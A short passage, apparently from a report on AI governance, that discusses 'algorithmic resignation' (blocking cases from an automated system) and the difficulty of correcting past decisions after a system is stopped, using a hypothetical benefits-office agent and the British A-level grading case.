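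Bhatt and Sargeant expect algorithmic resignation to save money, protect an organisation's reputation and help it comply with the law, but they do not test the idea in a real organisation. Algorithmic resignation also depends on controlling the software around the model. The benefits office could block cases before they reach the agent, but a customer who buys a finished product may need the supplier's help to do so.

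Stopping a system does not correct what it has already done. In most of the cases Johnson and colleagues studied where an organisation abandoned a deployed algorithm, it did not reconsider the algorithm's past decisions. Among the exceptions, British exam boards replaced algorithm-adjusted A-level grades with teachers' assessments after protests. If the benefits agent had worked for 100 days without review, about 4,000 of its decisions would be wrong. The office would have to look for them among 100,000 cases, starting with those in which the agent had stopped a payment.
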